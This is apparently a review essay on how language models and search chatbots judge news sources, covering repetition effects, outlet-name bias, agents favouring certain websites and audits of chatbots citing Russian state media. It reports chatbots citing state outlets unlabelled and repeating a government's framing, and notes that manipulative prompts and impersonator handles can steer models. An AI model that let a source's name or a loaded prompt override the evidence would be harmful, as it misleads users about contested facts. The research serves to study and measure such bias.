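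The effect in models resembles the one in people, but the similarity may be superficial. In the typical human experiment, people see a statement and rate it later, when they may have forgotten where they saw it. A model sees both copies of the statement at once, each with its source, so fading memory can't be the cause. Schuster and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so their results can't identify the actual cause. An early test came closer to the human design. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found in 2023 that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rated repeated statements as truer but not as more interesting or important.

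Naphade found a similar effect with real web pages. The dataset contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 documents on both sides. Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 69.8% of cases with paraphrases and 62.9% with different documents, and a Gemini 2.5 model switched in 75.6% and 63.7%. Different documents changed the answer more often only when the model had seen one or two.

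Some of this difference may come from style. An OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, while the other documents were ordinary web text of mixed quality, and earlier research cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models favour machine-written text. Paraphrases also had less of an advantage when the model started with one document on each side, which is closer to a real news dispute. In that setup, Llama 3.1 70B gave relatively more weight to new documents, though smaller models didn't do so consistently.

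Two studies from late 2026 complicate the claim that models respond to text and not to sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models short news reports of false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims after one report, 71% after three identical reports from three outlets, and none after three identical reports from the same outlet. For Microsoft's phi4, the figures were 21%, 90% and 62%.

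Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and showing it one account twice was enough to shift its answers. Metales and colleagues, by contrast, included no contradicting report, asked for a verdict of true or false, and ran a compressed version of the model. Perhaps extra names matter most when a model is judging whether to believe a single report, and extra text matters most when it has to choose between two versions, though nobody has tested this directly.

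Zhang and colleagues first repeated one speaker's report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker an observation of their own. The repeated report moved GPT-5.4's choice by 2.7 points, the second speaker moved it by another 1.3, and the separate observation moved it by 75.0. Qwen3.5 27B showed a similar pattern, at 2.0, 5.7 and 58.7 points. GPT-6 Sol moved 23.0 points in the opposite direction when a report was repeated. Claude Opus 4.7 was more susceptible to repetition, which moved its choice by 17.3 points, compared with 27.0 for a separate observation.

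These newer models distinguish new evidence from copies much better than the results of Schuster and colleagues would suggest. Part of the reason may be that they are better models, but the scenarios also stated which observation each report came from, whereas the tables about Sarah Kim gave only a source name. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used even more explicit prompts, which contained three reports from each of two sources and the exact degree to which a source's reports share the same errors. It scored how well models adjusted the weight of a source's reports to that degree. A model that ignored this overlap in errors would score 0, and one that used Bayes' rule perfectly would score 0.428. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.259.

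Current models can discount dependent reports when someone states the dependence in the prompt, though on average they fall short of the ideal. An agent reading the news seldom gets this information. Five sites that carry one agency's story may each add their own headline and byline, and the agent has to work out that they are a single report.

### From civil registries to state news agencies

The experiment's government sources are civil registries, district administrations and similar offices, and its questions concern matters that such offices record. Its ranking, which puts "government" at the top, therefore doesn't show that models will trust TASS and Xinhua. A civil registry is the obvious place to look up a birth date and has no obvious motive to falsify one, whereas Russia's defence ministry had a stake in announcing the capture of Kostiantynivka.

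The models may therefore be favouring either the body that keeps the record or governments in general, and the design can't distinguish between the two. A better test would have a ministry and a newspaper disagree about something that embarrasses the ministry, such as deaths in police custody. If the models still favoured the ministry, there would be more reason to worry about state media.

State news agencies fit badly into the four types because a model might treat one as either part of a government or a news organisation. Schuster and colleagues note that some real cases may not follow their ranking. Their experiment used only English, with American names and newspaper titles, so the ranking might also differ in Russian or Chinese.

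News sources rarely contradict each other as clearly as two tables that differ in one cell. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which compares Russian, Ukrainian and Western reporting on the war in Ukraine, found that outlets select different facts and frame them differently, and rarely rebut each other openly. After an airstrike, Russian media might describe a precise hit on a military target while Western media report eyewitness accounts that don't match that description. An agent has to notice that such reports conflict before it can weigh the sources. Even on plain yes-or-no questions, Naphade's models detected contradictions in roughly 90% of cases but assigned documents to the correct side only about 76% of the time.

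News also has dates, which the tables lacked. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), a test with conflicting texts, figures and forecasts, found that models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability. Favoring recent evidence is often sensible, because a later report can correct an earlier one, but it is risky in a propaganda dispute, where either side can publish again. An agent that followed the newest statement about Kostiantynivka would have accepted Zelensky's denial on 4 July and might have returned to the Russian version after the ministry's next briefing.

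#### Anonymous channels

The closest thing to an anonymous Telegram channel in the controlled experiments is a random username such as @GrantedMortal7505. Those results suggest that a model would rank the channel below a newspaper, which is reasonable. They also suggest it would rank a channel with many subscribers above one with few, and any channel above a page with no source, though neither rule is much of a guide to accuracy. Schuster and colleagues compared popularity only within a type of source, so their results don't show whether a model would rank a channel with a million subscribers above a small local paper. Unlike the invented users, a Telegram channel also has a history of posts that a reader can check.

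*How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (2025) describes TeleFlash, a tool that uses a language model to summarise posts from public Telegram channels for reporters covering conflicts. It displays view and forward counts but has no way to assess credibility, which the journalists interviewed for the project had repeatedly called essential. If the model in such a tool reads the counts along with the posts, it may treat reach as a sign of reliability, as the thirteen models did with follower counts.

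#### Real names and models that reason

Very few tests use real outlet names and reports that contradict each other. No published experiment seems to have made a model choose between a real state agency, a real wire service and a real Telegram channel on a disputed event. Metales and colleagues replaced their invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News, but the famous names didn't raise acceptance in any of the four models. When the reports were identical copies, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But all the reports in that test agreed, so it can't show which outlet a model would believe if they conflicted.

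Few studies have tested the effect of reasoning. The models Schuster and colleagues tested could not reason before answering, and they warn that other ways of testing might give different results. When Naphade asked models to reason step by step about the documents after a first answer, their average probabilities moved by less than one percentage point. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model built to reason, had the highest switching rate of the four models when it read paraphrases, at 76.5%. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol followed the observers' track records perfectly. Zhang and colleagues ran it on its provider's standard settings and didn't compare it with and without reasoning, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed to that result.

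A model can also doubt a claim in its written reasoning and then endorse it anyway. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, the lone dissenter backed an estimate with an impossibly narrow margin of error. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed this claim alone, it identified the flaw every time. When it saw the whole dispute in the business scenario, it questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 15.4% of cases, and it still endorsed the dissenter in about two thirds of those.

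## Does the outlet's name outweigh what the article says?

The outlet's name often outweighs what the article says. When two articles tell the same story equally well, most models tested pick the one with the better-regarded outlet's name. In searches for products, hotels and research papers, agents have also picked worse items from websites they favour over better ones from websites they avoid. There is much less evidence that a trusted name makes a model believe a false report, because the experiments rarely used reports later shown to be true or false.

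Most of the outlets here are real, unlike the newspapers and registries that Schuster and colleagues invented, so a model can draw on whatever it learned about these outlets in training.

### The same story under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and ten open-weight models with at most 15 billion parameters. An OpenAI model wrote 25 pairs of short news items. Both items in a pair described the same event, such as a concert in Chicago that ended early because of rain, but in different words. The researchers put an outlet's name on each item and told each tested model to act as an experienced editor and choose which of the two to publish, based on journalistic standards.

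An outlet's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it won. If names made no difference, every outlet would score close to 50%. Among 60 outlets from across the American political spectrum, the scores had a standard deviation of 21 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 18 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 4 for a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If a model ranked all 60 outlets and always chose the higher-ranked one, the standard deviation would be about 29 points.

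Seven of the twelve models came close to 29 when the researchers showed no articles and asked which of two outlets had higher standards. The preferences were weaker in every model except the smallest when the models had articles to read. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between the preferences models state and the ones they act on. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how to rank the outlets.

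Khan and colleagues also used an international set, with 20 outlets each from the United States, Europe and China. The Chinese group mixed state outlets, such as Xinhua, *People's Daily* and *Global Times*, with commercial portals such as Sina and Sohu. All twelve models had weaker preferences in this set than in the American one. No model always chose Western outlets over Chinese ones, at least for routine stories like these. Doing so would have produced a standard deviation of at least 24 points, and the highest was 19. The international set didn't include Reuters or the Associated Press, so the experiment never paired either of them with Xinhua.

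Using an outlet's name to choose between two equally good articles does little harm by itself. The harder test is whether the name still affects the agent's choice when one article is better than the other.

### Swapping the names on real articles

For that test, Khan and colleagues used AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. They gave each model three articles about an event, one from each group, and asked which it would publish. They repeated this for 3,855 events, first with the outlets' names hidden, then shown, and then swapped between articles.

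Swapping the outlets' names on their articles separates a model's trust in an outlet from its agreement with what the outlet publishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks the left-leaning outlet's article for 45% of events and the right-leaning outlet's for 15%. This gap could come from the names or the text, so the experimenter puts each outlet's name on the other's articles. The model will still pick the right-leaning outlet's articles 15% of the time if only the text matters, but 45% of the time if only the name does. A result of 35% would suggest that the name accounts for about 20 points of the 30-point gap and the text for the other 10.

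Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models picked, and swapping the names clearly changed their choices too. The models picked right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. These shifts matched the rankings from the first experiment, in which left-leaning and centrist outlets had scored higher. Smaller models again showed little preference, and telling the models not to favour any outlet barely helped.

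Given these results, a model that seems politically biased because it mostly recommends left-leaning coverage may be following the outlets' reputations more than their politics. Khan and colleagues conclude that the outlet's name is the dominant influence, though the models' choices were also skewed against right-leaning articles for other reasons.

The swap has limits. A model may still recognise an outlet by its style when the name is hidden. The three articles also seldom contradicted each other on a fact, and choosing the one that best meets "journalistic standards" is a different task from working out which one is true.

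A preference for certain outlets can also affect which ones a chatbot cites. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected news articles from 2024 labeled left-leaning or right-leaning and found that models consistently cited left-leaning sources more. Citation rates alone can't show whether the difference comes from the outlets or from what they published, but Dai and colleagues attribute more of it to the outlets, as their title, *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, indicates.

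In 2025 Germani and Spitale reported a related effect from source framing, which means changing who a text is attributed to without changing the text. The headline of the press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias*, adds "until source is revealed". In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the names strengthened a skew that the articles themselves also produced, so their results fit the second half of that headline better than the first.

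### How a name changes the reading of an article

An outlet's name can also change what a model takes an article to mean. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify articles as left, centre or right, which they scored as −1, 0 and 1. They first showed each article without a source and then under the names of nine outlets, including Fox News, *The Guardian* and the BBC. The effect of a name is the difference between the two scores:

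shift = score with the name − score without it

If a model calls an article centrist when no outlet is named and right-leaning when the article is labeled Fox News, the shift is +1. Park and Kim averaged these shifts over 4,500 articles from AllSides and repeated the test on another 1,273.

All six main models shifted towards the outlet's known political leaning. GPT-4.1 shifted least. On a scale from 0 to 1, its shift on the AllSides articles was 0.27, compared with 0.48 for Google's Gemma 2 27B. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families were more sensitive to names than smaller ones, and post-trained models were more sensitive than versions with only pretraining. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, did not differ significantly from the others.

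The Associated Press, the only wire service among the nine, had notably little effect, so a model that reads an AP story probably doesn't start from a strong assumption about its politics. AllSides moved the AP out of the neutral category in 2022, but Park and Kim suggest that the training data mostly reflects its older reputation for neutrality.

Invented outlet names shifted the classifications too. Park and Kim made up names by combining parts of real ones, such as "Millennial Times". In Qwen2.5 72B, the right-sounding invented names moved the average score 0.45 to the right, and the left-sounding ones moved it 0.28 to the left. The models could not have learned anything about these outlets' records, because the outlets don't exist. A model may therefore treat a new outlet as partisan because of its name, before the outlet has published enough for anyone to judge.

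In the smaller dataset, where people had labelled individual articles, the outlet's name had more influence when an article had no strong slant. This makes sense, since a reader who can't tell an article's politics from the text has more reason to look at the source. It also means plain factual reporting is more susceptible to the effect than an opinion column. When Park and Kim asked for summaries, the outlet's name also subtly changed the emotional tone of the summaries. If an agent summarizes a report before weighing it against others, the outlet's reputation could have some influence on its notes, even if they leave out the name.

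### Web addresses, handles and impersonators

An agent may see only an outlet's web address in a list of search results, or its handle on a social media post, without its name. Khan and colleagues repeated their first experiment with web addresses and handles in place of the names. Many models ranked the outlets in much the same order as before, which suggests that they associate *The New York Times* with nytimes.com and @nytimes.

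Models linked a handle to its outlet less reliably when the handle looked unlike the outlet's name. GPT-4.1 nano chose items from Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the name, but in only 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck and 51% when it saw the account's address on X, both close to random choice. The organisation's own web address didn't cause this drop.

Impersonators could exploit this. If a model judges an account by how closely its handle resembles a famous name, a fake account that spells out the name could seem more credible than a real one that abbreviates it. Khan and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test fake accounts. Park and Kim's results with invented outlets make it more plausible, because they show that models respond to the words in a name whether or not a real organisation uses it.

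Models use background facts about an outlet too inconsistently for those facts to replace its name. Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with follower counts or founding dates. GPT-4.1 mini appeared to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to larger followings when choosing between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the equivalent number of years since then.

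### Worse products from favoured websites

The researchers chose the articles in these experiments. An agent that runs its own searches gets a messier list, with some results that really are better than others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this in October with twelve agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents searched for shopping products, hotels and research papers, but not news.

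For each of 4,822 requests, the agent wrote a query, received up to ten results with titles, text and web addresses, and selected one or more. A separate model, which could not see the sources, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

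Each of the twelve agents preferred some websites and avoided others. All of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. Among the most common websites, the median preferred site had a 15-percentage-point advantage over an average website, and the median avoided site had an 18-point disadvantage.

Song and colleagues next compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. They counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one item.

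| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The 68% applies only to pairs with the worse item on a preferred website and the better one on an avoided website, and it leaves out cases in which the agent took both items or neither, so it doesn't mean that agents made bad choices two-thirds of the time. The researchers also identified the preferred websites from the same agents' choices in the same searches. If those websites had better items in ways that the list of requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions, some of the gap would reflect quality.

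Two further experiments show that the source itself had an effect. In the first, the researchers hid all web addresses and website names. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred websites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided ones by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. An imitation address could therefore mislead an agent even if the page never mentions the outlet it imitates, though this experiment used only real addresses.

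In the second, Song and colleagues took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped their sources, the same idea as the swap on AllSides. The agents chose the same content more often when it appeared to come from a preferred website.

| Search | Smallest gain from a preferred source (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 19.2 (GPT-5.4 nano) | 64.7 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
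| Hotels | 2.5 (Llama 4 Scout) | 24.1 (GPT-5.4 nano) |
| Research papers | 8.8 (Qwen2.5 32B) | 21.4 (Llama 4 Maverick) |

For hotels, three of the twelve gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All the other gains were statistically significant.

How far this carries over to news is unclear. An outlet's name is better evidence that a report is true than a booking website's name is that a room meets the user's needs, because the outlet gathers and checks its own reports, while the website lists hotels that others build and run. A preference for Reuters over a tabloid is therefore easier to justify than one for Booking.com over Expedia. Still, an agent searching for news also has to choose from titles, extracts and web addresses, and agents that let a website's name outweigh a clear shortfall in a hotel might well let an outlet's name outweigh a shortfall in a report. Most of the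 models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest agents of late 2026 might do better.

### A score for every masthead

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao measured how strongly an outlet's name affects an image-reading model and traced the effect inside it. They made pictures of news pages by placing the names or logos of eight outlets above six articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir and a telescope. They then asked the model to answer yes or no to the question "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?"

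The researchers recorded how probable the model considered each answer and expressed the result in log-odds:

credibility score = ln(probability of yes / probability of no)

A score of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model in the study, Reuters scored +5.80, meaning yes was about 330 times as likely as no. The *National Enquirer* scored −4.59, meaning no was about 100 times as likely as yes. *The New York Times* scored highest, at +6.32, which is 10.91 points above the *Enquirer*.

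Page layout can't explain much of the gap in scores. The four better-regarded outlets always appeared on a broadsheet layout and the other four on a tabloid layout, but with no name on the page, scores for the two layouts differed by only about one point. Within the tabloid layout, replacing the *Daily Mail*'s name with the *Enquirer*'s lowered the score by 6.07 points.

Logos alone also affected the scores, which covered a range of 7.08 points when the page showed a logo without the outlet's name. The BBC's logo scored higher than its name. On screenshots of seven real news sites, the range was 9.25 points, so the effect isn't limited to artificial pages.

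Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article, with the same facts, to compare the effect of the outlet's name with that of the content. One version cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language.

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Better-regarded outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Less-regarded outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

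Changing the outlet moved the score by about 5.8 points, about 1.8 times as much as changing the sourcing, which moved it by about 3.2. The model still said yes to a poorly sourced article under a trusted name and no to a well-sourced one under a distrusted name. It could tell good sourcing from poor sourcing. When the researchers asked whether an article cited specific named sources, the model's answer depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet.

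The outlet's name outweighed the article's sourcing in five of the seven models the researchers tested. The ratio of the name's effect to the sourcing's ranged from 0.44 in SmolVLM-2B to 3.44 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In four models, a web address in the browser bar (nytimes.com or infowars.com) also outweighed the sourcing when the outlet's name appeared nowhere else on the page.

The wording of the question weakens this result considerably, because the question was about the news source, not the article or any claim in it. Someone who read a well-sourced article in the *National Enquirer* could sensibly answer that the paper still isn't a trustworthy news source. The wording may also explain why a famous journalist's byline and a named expert in the text made so little difference, since neither changes who published the article. With four other wordings, the range of scores across the outlets shrank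 from 10.91 points to between 3.3 and 4.6. The comparison of names with sourcing used only the original wording, so the ratio of 1.8 might not hold for a question about whether the article is true.

### Where the judgment appears inside the model

Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes its input in 28 successive steps, called layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every piece of the page and the question. It produces its answer from the list at the last position. Liao and Cao used two methods to find where the credibility score appears in this sequence.

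Probing tests whether a piece of information is present in a model's activations. For each layer, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts the credibility score from the activations at the last position after that layer. They left out each outlet in turn and tested the formula on it. The prediction was best at layer 19, where it accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A simpler probe that only sorted outlets into high and low groups was perfectly accurate even at the first layer. It had probably learned to recognise the individual names, since a similar probe also learned arbitrary labels for the same outlets fairly well.

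Activation patching tests whether the information affects the answer. The researchers ran the model on a *Daily Mail* page and saved the numbers at the last position after one layer. Next they ran it on the same article under the *National Enquirer*'s name. At the same layer, they replaced the numbers at the last position with the saved ones and let the model finish. If the answer doesn't change, the replaced numbers carry nothing that separates the two outlets. If the score rises to the *Daily Mail*'s level, they carry the whole difference. The measure is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

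transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Daily Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

The transfer rose from 0.05 at layer 18 to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. The average score was −4.59 for the *Enquirer* and +1.48 for the *Daily Mail*, so a transfer of 0.37 raises the *Enquirer* to about −2.3, and a transfer of 0.85 raises it to about +0.6, which changes the answer from no to yes. A second model, InternVL3-8B, showed a similar rise at about the same relative depth, roughly two-thirds of the way through its layers.

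Liao and Cao conclude that the judgment forms at layers 19 to 21. But they replaced numbers only at the last position, so their evidence shows only at which layers the judgment reaches that position, from which the model answers. The model could have computed the outlet's standing earlier, at the positions of the masthead, and then passed the result to the last position.

They also used patching to compare the effects of the name and the sourcing. Between layers 19 and 21, the average transfer was 0.76 for the name and 0.75 for the sourcing. Both apparently pass through the same part of the model, and the name has more influence because it produces a larger difference there. Shifting the model's activations in a "low credibility" direction also lowered the scores of trusted outlets, which is further evidence that the model uses this information.

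The experiment is small for such a detailed account. It covers eight British or American outlets, plus a few added for a side test. It also uses six harmless articles and a yes-or-no question, which is very different from judging a contested report about a war. The study explains fairly well how these models answer a question about an outlet's credibility, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism determines which of two conflicting reports a model believes.

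### When is it reasonable to rely on the name?

Relying on an outlet's reputation is often sensible. An agent can't interview witnesses, and a fabricated article can quote a named official or cite a public record as easily as a true one. Those details are weak evidence unless the agent checks them. An outlet's record is usually harder to fake. Liao and Cao accept that most of the trust they measured is warranted, and Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable. Song and colleagues also found that agents tended to prefer websites whose items met users' requirements well.

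Reputation is sometimes the best information available. In Song and colleagues' shopping searches, some agents chose an item with no listed price because they reasoned that the retailer was usually cheap. That was a reasonable guess, and the preference weakened when the researchers supplied the price. Similarly, a careful news reader would rely less on the outlet's reputation the more evidence an article gives.

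Bayes' rule also allows the outlet's name to have a strong effect. Under the rule, evidence from the source and evidence from the content add together in log-odds if the two are independent. The model in *Brand-as-Memory* behaved roughly this way, since better sourcing raised the score by about the same amount for both groups of outlets. So the model didn't necessarily make a mistake by giving the name more weight than the sourcing. Checking whether the weights were right would require data on how accurate the outlets actually are.

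Suppose one outlet's reports of a certain kind are true 95% of the time and another's 70%. If nothing else distinguishes two such reports, the outlets' names justify a difference of ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 2.1 points. A difference of 10.91 points would be justified if one outlet were right 99.6% of the time and the other 0.4%, and no real newspaper is wrong that consistently. A model that applied such a large difference to individual claims would be relying on names far too much. But the 10.91 points came from a question about outlets, so they don't show that the model does this.

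A direct test would give models conflicting reports about events whose outcomes are now known but were not in their training data. The models would have to judge which report is true, with the outlets' names shown, hidden and swapped. If they were more accurate with the names hidden, or more confident in a trusted outlet's reports than its record justified, they would be relying on names too much. The test would need enough cases in which the less prestigious source was right. The fighting over Tabaivka in 2024 is one candidate, since DeepState's account was more accurate than Russia's.

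It would also help to check whether a model trusts an outlet more on the subjects that outlet covers best. Models can make this distinction with research journals. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, papers credited to *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when they were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. News outlets' scores depended much less on the subject, perhaps because most outlets cover everything. But a local paper's reporters may know far more about their town than a famous national paper's do, so a model that always preferred the national paper would be misusing that paper's reputation.

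## How do deployed chatbots treat openly state-run media?

Chatbots that search the web often cite state-run media, especially when people ask in Russian, and they rarely mention that a government runs the source. But in most recent audits, chatbots rejected governments' false claims more often than they repeated them.

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled what the model read. In an audit, researchers instead put questions to a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and record the answers it gives using the live web. Audits show what users get, but the auditor can rarely tell whether the search engine, the model or a filter produced the result.

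### One election, three languages

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) is the largest audit. It comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which NATO accredits but does not command, and studied what Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) told people about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026.

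The researchers asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks before and after the vote, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda. The questions covered voting procedures, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security. The researchers then counted how many of the 18,263 answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

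| Language of the question | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Cited a source owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The two columns support different conclusions. The wider count includes bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. The chatbots cited it more than any other source in the count, so someone who disagreed with that judgment would get a much lower total. The narrower count is closer to state media in the usual sense, though the chatbots also cited non-media bodies such as Russia's foreign ministry.

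Russian-language answers cited such sources about nine times as often as Latvian ones on the wider count and about thirteen times as often on the narrower one. Russian produced the higher rate on 52 of the 54 questions, so a few unusual questions don't explain the gap.

The sample contains only 54 distinct questions, so it is less varied than its size suggests. If every question went to every product in every language equally often, the researchers asked each question about 28 times. This repetition is a good way to measure how consistently the products behave, but the percentages still depend on which questions the researchers chose.

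#### Differences between products

Gemini cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers and Claude in 41.4%. The rate was 20% for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI's search service. For state-owned sources alone, the highest rate was nearly ten times the lowest.

All four products could search the same web, so these gaps must come largely from how the companies built the products. Google runs both the product with the highest rate and one with less than half that rate, so ranking the companies would mean little.

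Part of the difference may also come from the number of links in each answer. An answer counts if it has at least one citation of the relevant kind, and the chance of that rises with every link. If a share p of a product's citations come from such sources, and each citation is independent of the others, then for an answer with k links:

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each link independently has a 5% chance of leading to state-run media, an answer with five links has about a 23% chance of including at least one such link, and an answer with fifteen has about a 54% chance. A product that cites more links would therefore look worse even if it chose its sources just as carefully. This effect alone is unlikely to produce a tenfold gap, but it could account for some of the smaller gaps.

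During the study, shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, which Propastop suggests may reflect a change in Claude's search or filtering. A ten-week average hides such a change, which can also make an audit's figures out of date by the time they are published.

#### Why Russian?

Citations of hostile sources didn't increase as the vote approached, though one would expect an increase from a campaign timed to influence it. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, a covert group of sites discussed in the next section. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to how the products retrieve pages.

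Their comparison with Sweden's 2026 election supports this. In 13,476 answers in five languages, hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian-language answers but 0.1% of the Swedish ones. The rate was also below 1% in Arabic and Somali, so the chatbots don't simply do worse in immigrant or minority languages. A question in Russian seems to lead them to Russian-language pages, many of which the Russian state or its allies publish. The rate was higher in Latvia, which has Russian-language outlets of its own, such as bb.lv.

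The chatbots cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, particularly history, language policy and minority rights, so a lack of other coverage doesn't explain much of the pattern. Up to 80% of answers about whether Russian speakers in Latvia face discrimination cited at least one.

Even so, the answers were mostly accurate on points the researchers could check. Claude, for example, cited Russia's Central Election Commission on how Latvia's electoral system works, although Latvian authorities publish the same information. The facts may have been right, but a reader could conclude that a Russian government body is a normal source for Latvian election rules.

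A bigger problem is that chatbots rarely label state media. Among answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media, only 5.4% identified them as such. The Russian government is a party to the argument in the discrimination question, so a thorough answer might well include its view, but readers need to know that the view is the government's.

### When it is right to cite TASS

Citing a state outlet can be entirely correct. For example, TASS reported on a video in which Denis Pushilin, a Russian-installed official, spoke about advances near the village of Poltavka. If a user asks what Pushilin said, TASS is a good source, perhaps the best one after the video itself, because a state agency has little reason to misquote its own side. The sentence "Pushilin said that Russian forces were advancing near Poltavka, according to the Russian state agency TASS" is therefore probably true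 even if Russian forces were not advancing there.

The same article is much weaker evidence about the front, because TASS is a poor source on the fighting. A chatbot misuses the article if it cites it to state that "Russian forces are advancing near Poltavka."

The audits measure several behaviours. A chatbot cites a state outlet when it names or links to the outlet, repeats the outlet's claim when it passes it on unchallenged, and endorses the claim when it presents it as true in its own words. It may also supply an outlet's articles at the user's request. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) accepts that a chatbot may cite even a sanctioned or hostile site, provided it clearly identifies the source and gives context, including a rebuttal where needed.

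*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 8% of the answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites and 5% repeated disinformation, so at least 3% referred to such a site without repeating disinformation.

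A chatbot can also pass on a state's message without citing the state, which a count of links to state media would miss. In September 2025 the Baltic investigative outlet Re:Baltica asked five free chatbots four questions on subjects such as the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states. Its *Experiment* (2025) found no direct links to propaganda in the Latvian-language answers, but some answers linked to Wikipedia articles into which someone had inserted false statements. Claude's answer in Russian described the occupation as events related to the countries' "accession" to the USSR, then added that most of the international community considers it an occupation and annexation.

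Gemini gave the cleanest answers in that small test but had the highest rate in the Latvian election study a year later. The questions and scoring differed, so Gemini didn't necessarily get worse. Four questions are far too few to establish which chatbot is safest, and even a sound ranking may not last a year.

### The question shapes the sources

An earlier audit seems to contradict the finding about language. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on the war in Ukraine. Nearly 18% of 300 answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The language of the question made little difference and the topic mattered more, according to ISD's press release (*Talking Points*, 2025).

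But ISD asked in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and not in Russian. The Latvian and Swedish studies found their largest gaps between Russian and the other languages, so their results are compatible with ISD's. ISD's sample was also too small to detect modest differences. With 60 answers per language, a rate of 18% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The wording of the user's question had a clearer effect. ISD tested neutral, biased and openly manipulative questions. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*, which relays a report by Wired, puts the rate of Russian state-attributed sources at about 25% for the manipulative questions and just over 10% for the neutral ones. An Estonian study from June 2026, reported in BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), also found that propaganda-style prompts could still steer many AI systems.

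Some of this is unavoidable, because someone who asks for evidence of a claim that only Russian outlets make has more or less asked for Russian outlets. A search engine would return them too. The neutral questions better reflect what an ordinary user sees, and an overall figure such as 18% depends partly on how many loaded questions the auditor included.

### How often do chatbots repeat a state's false claims?

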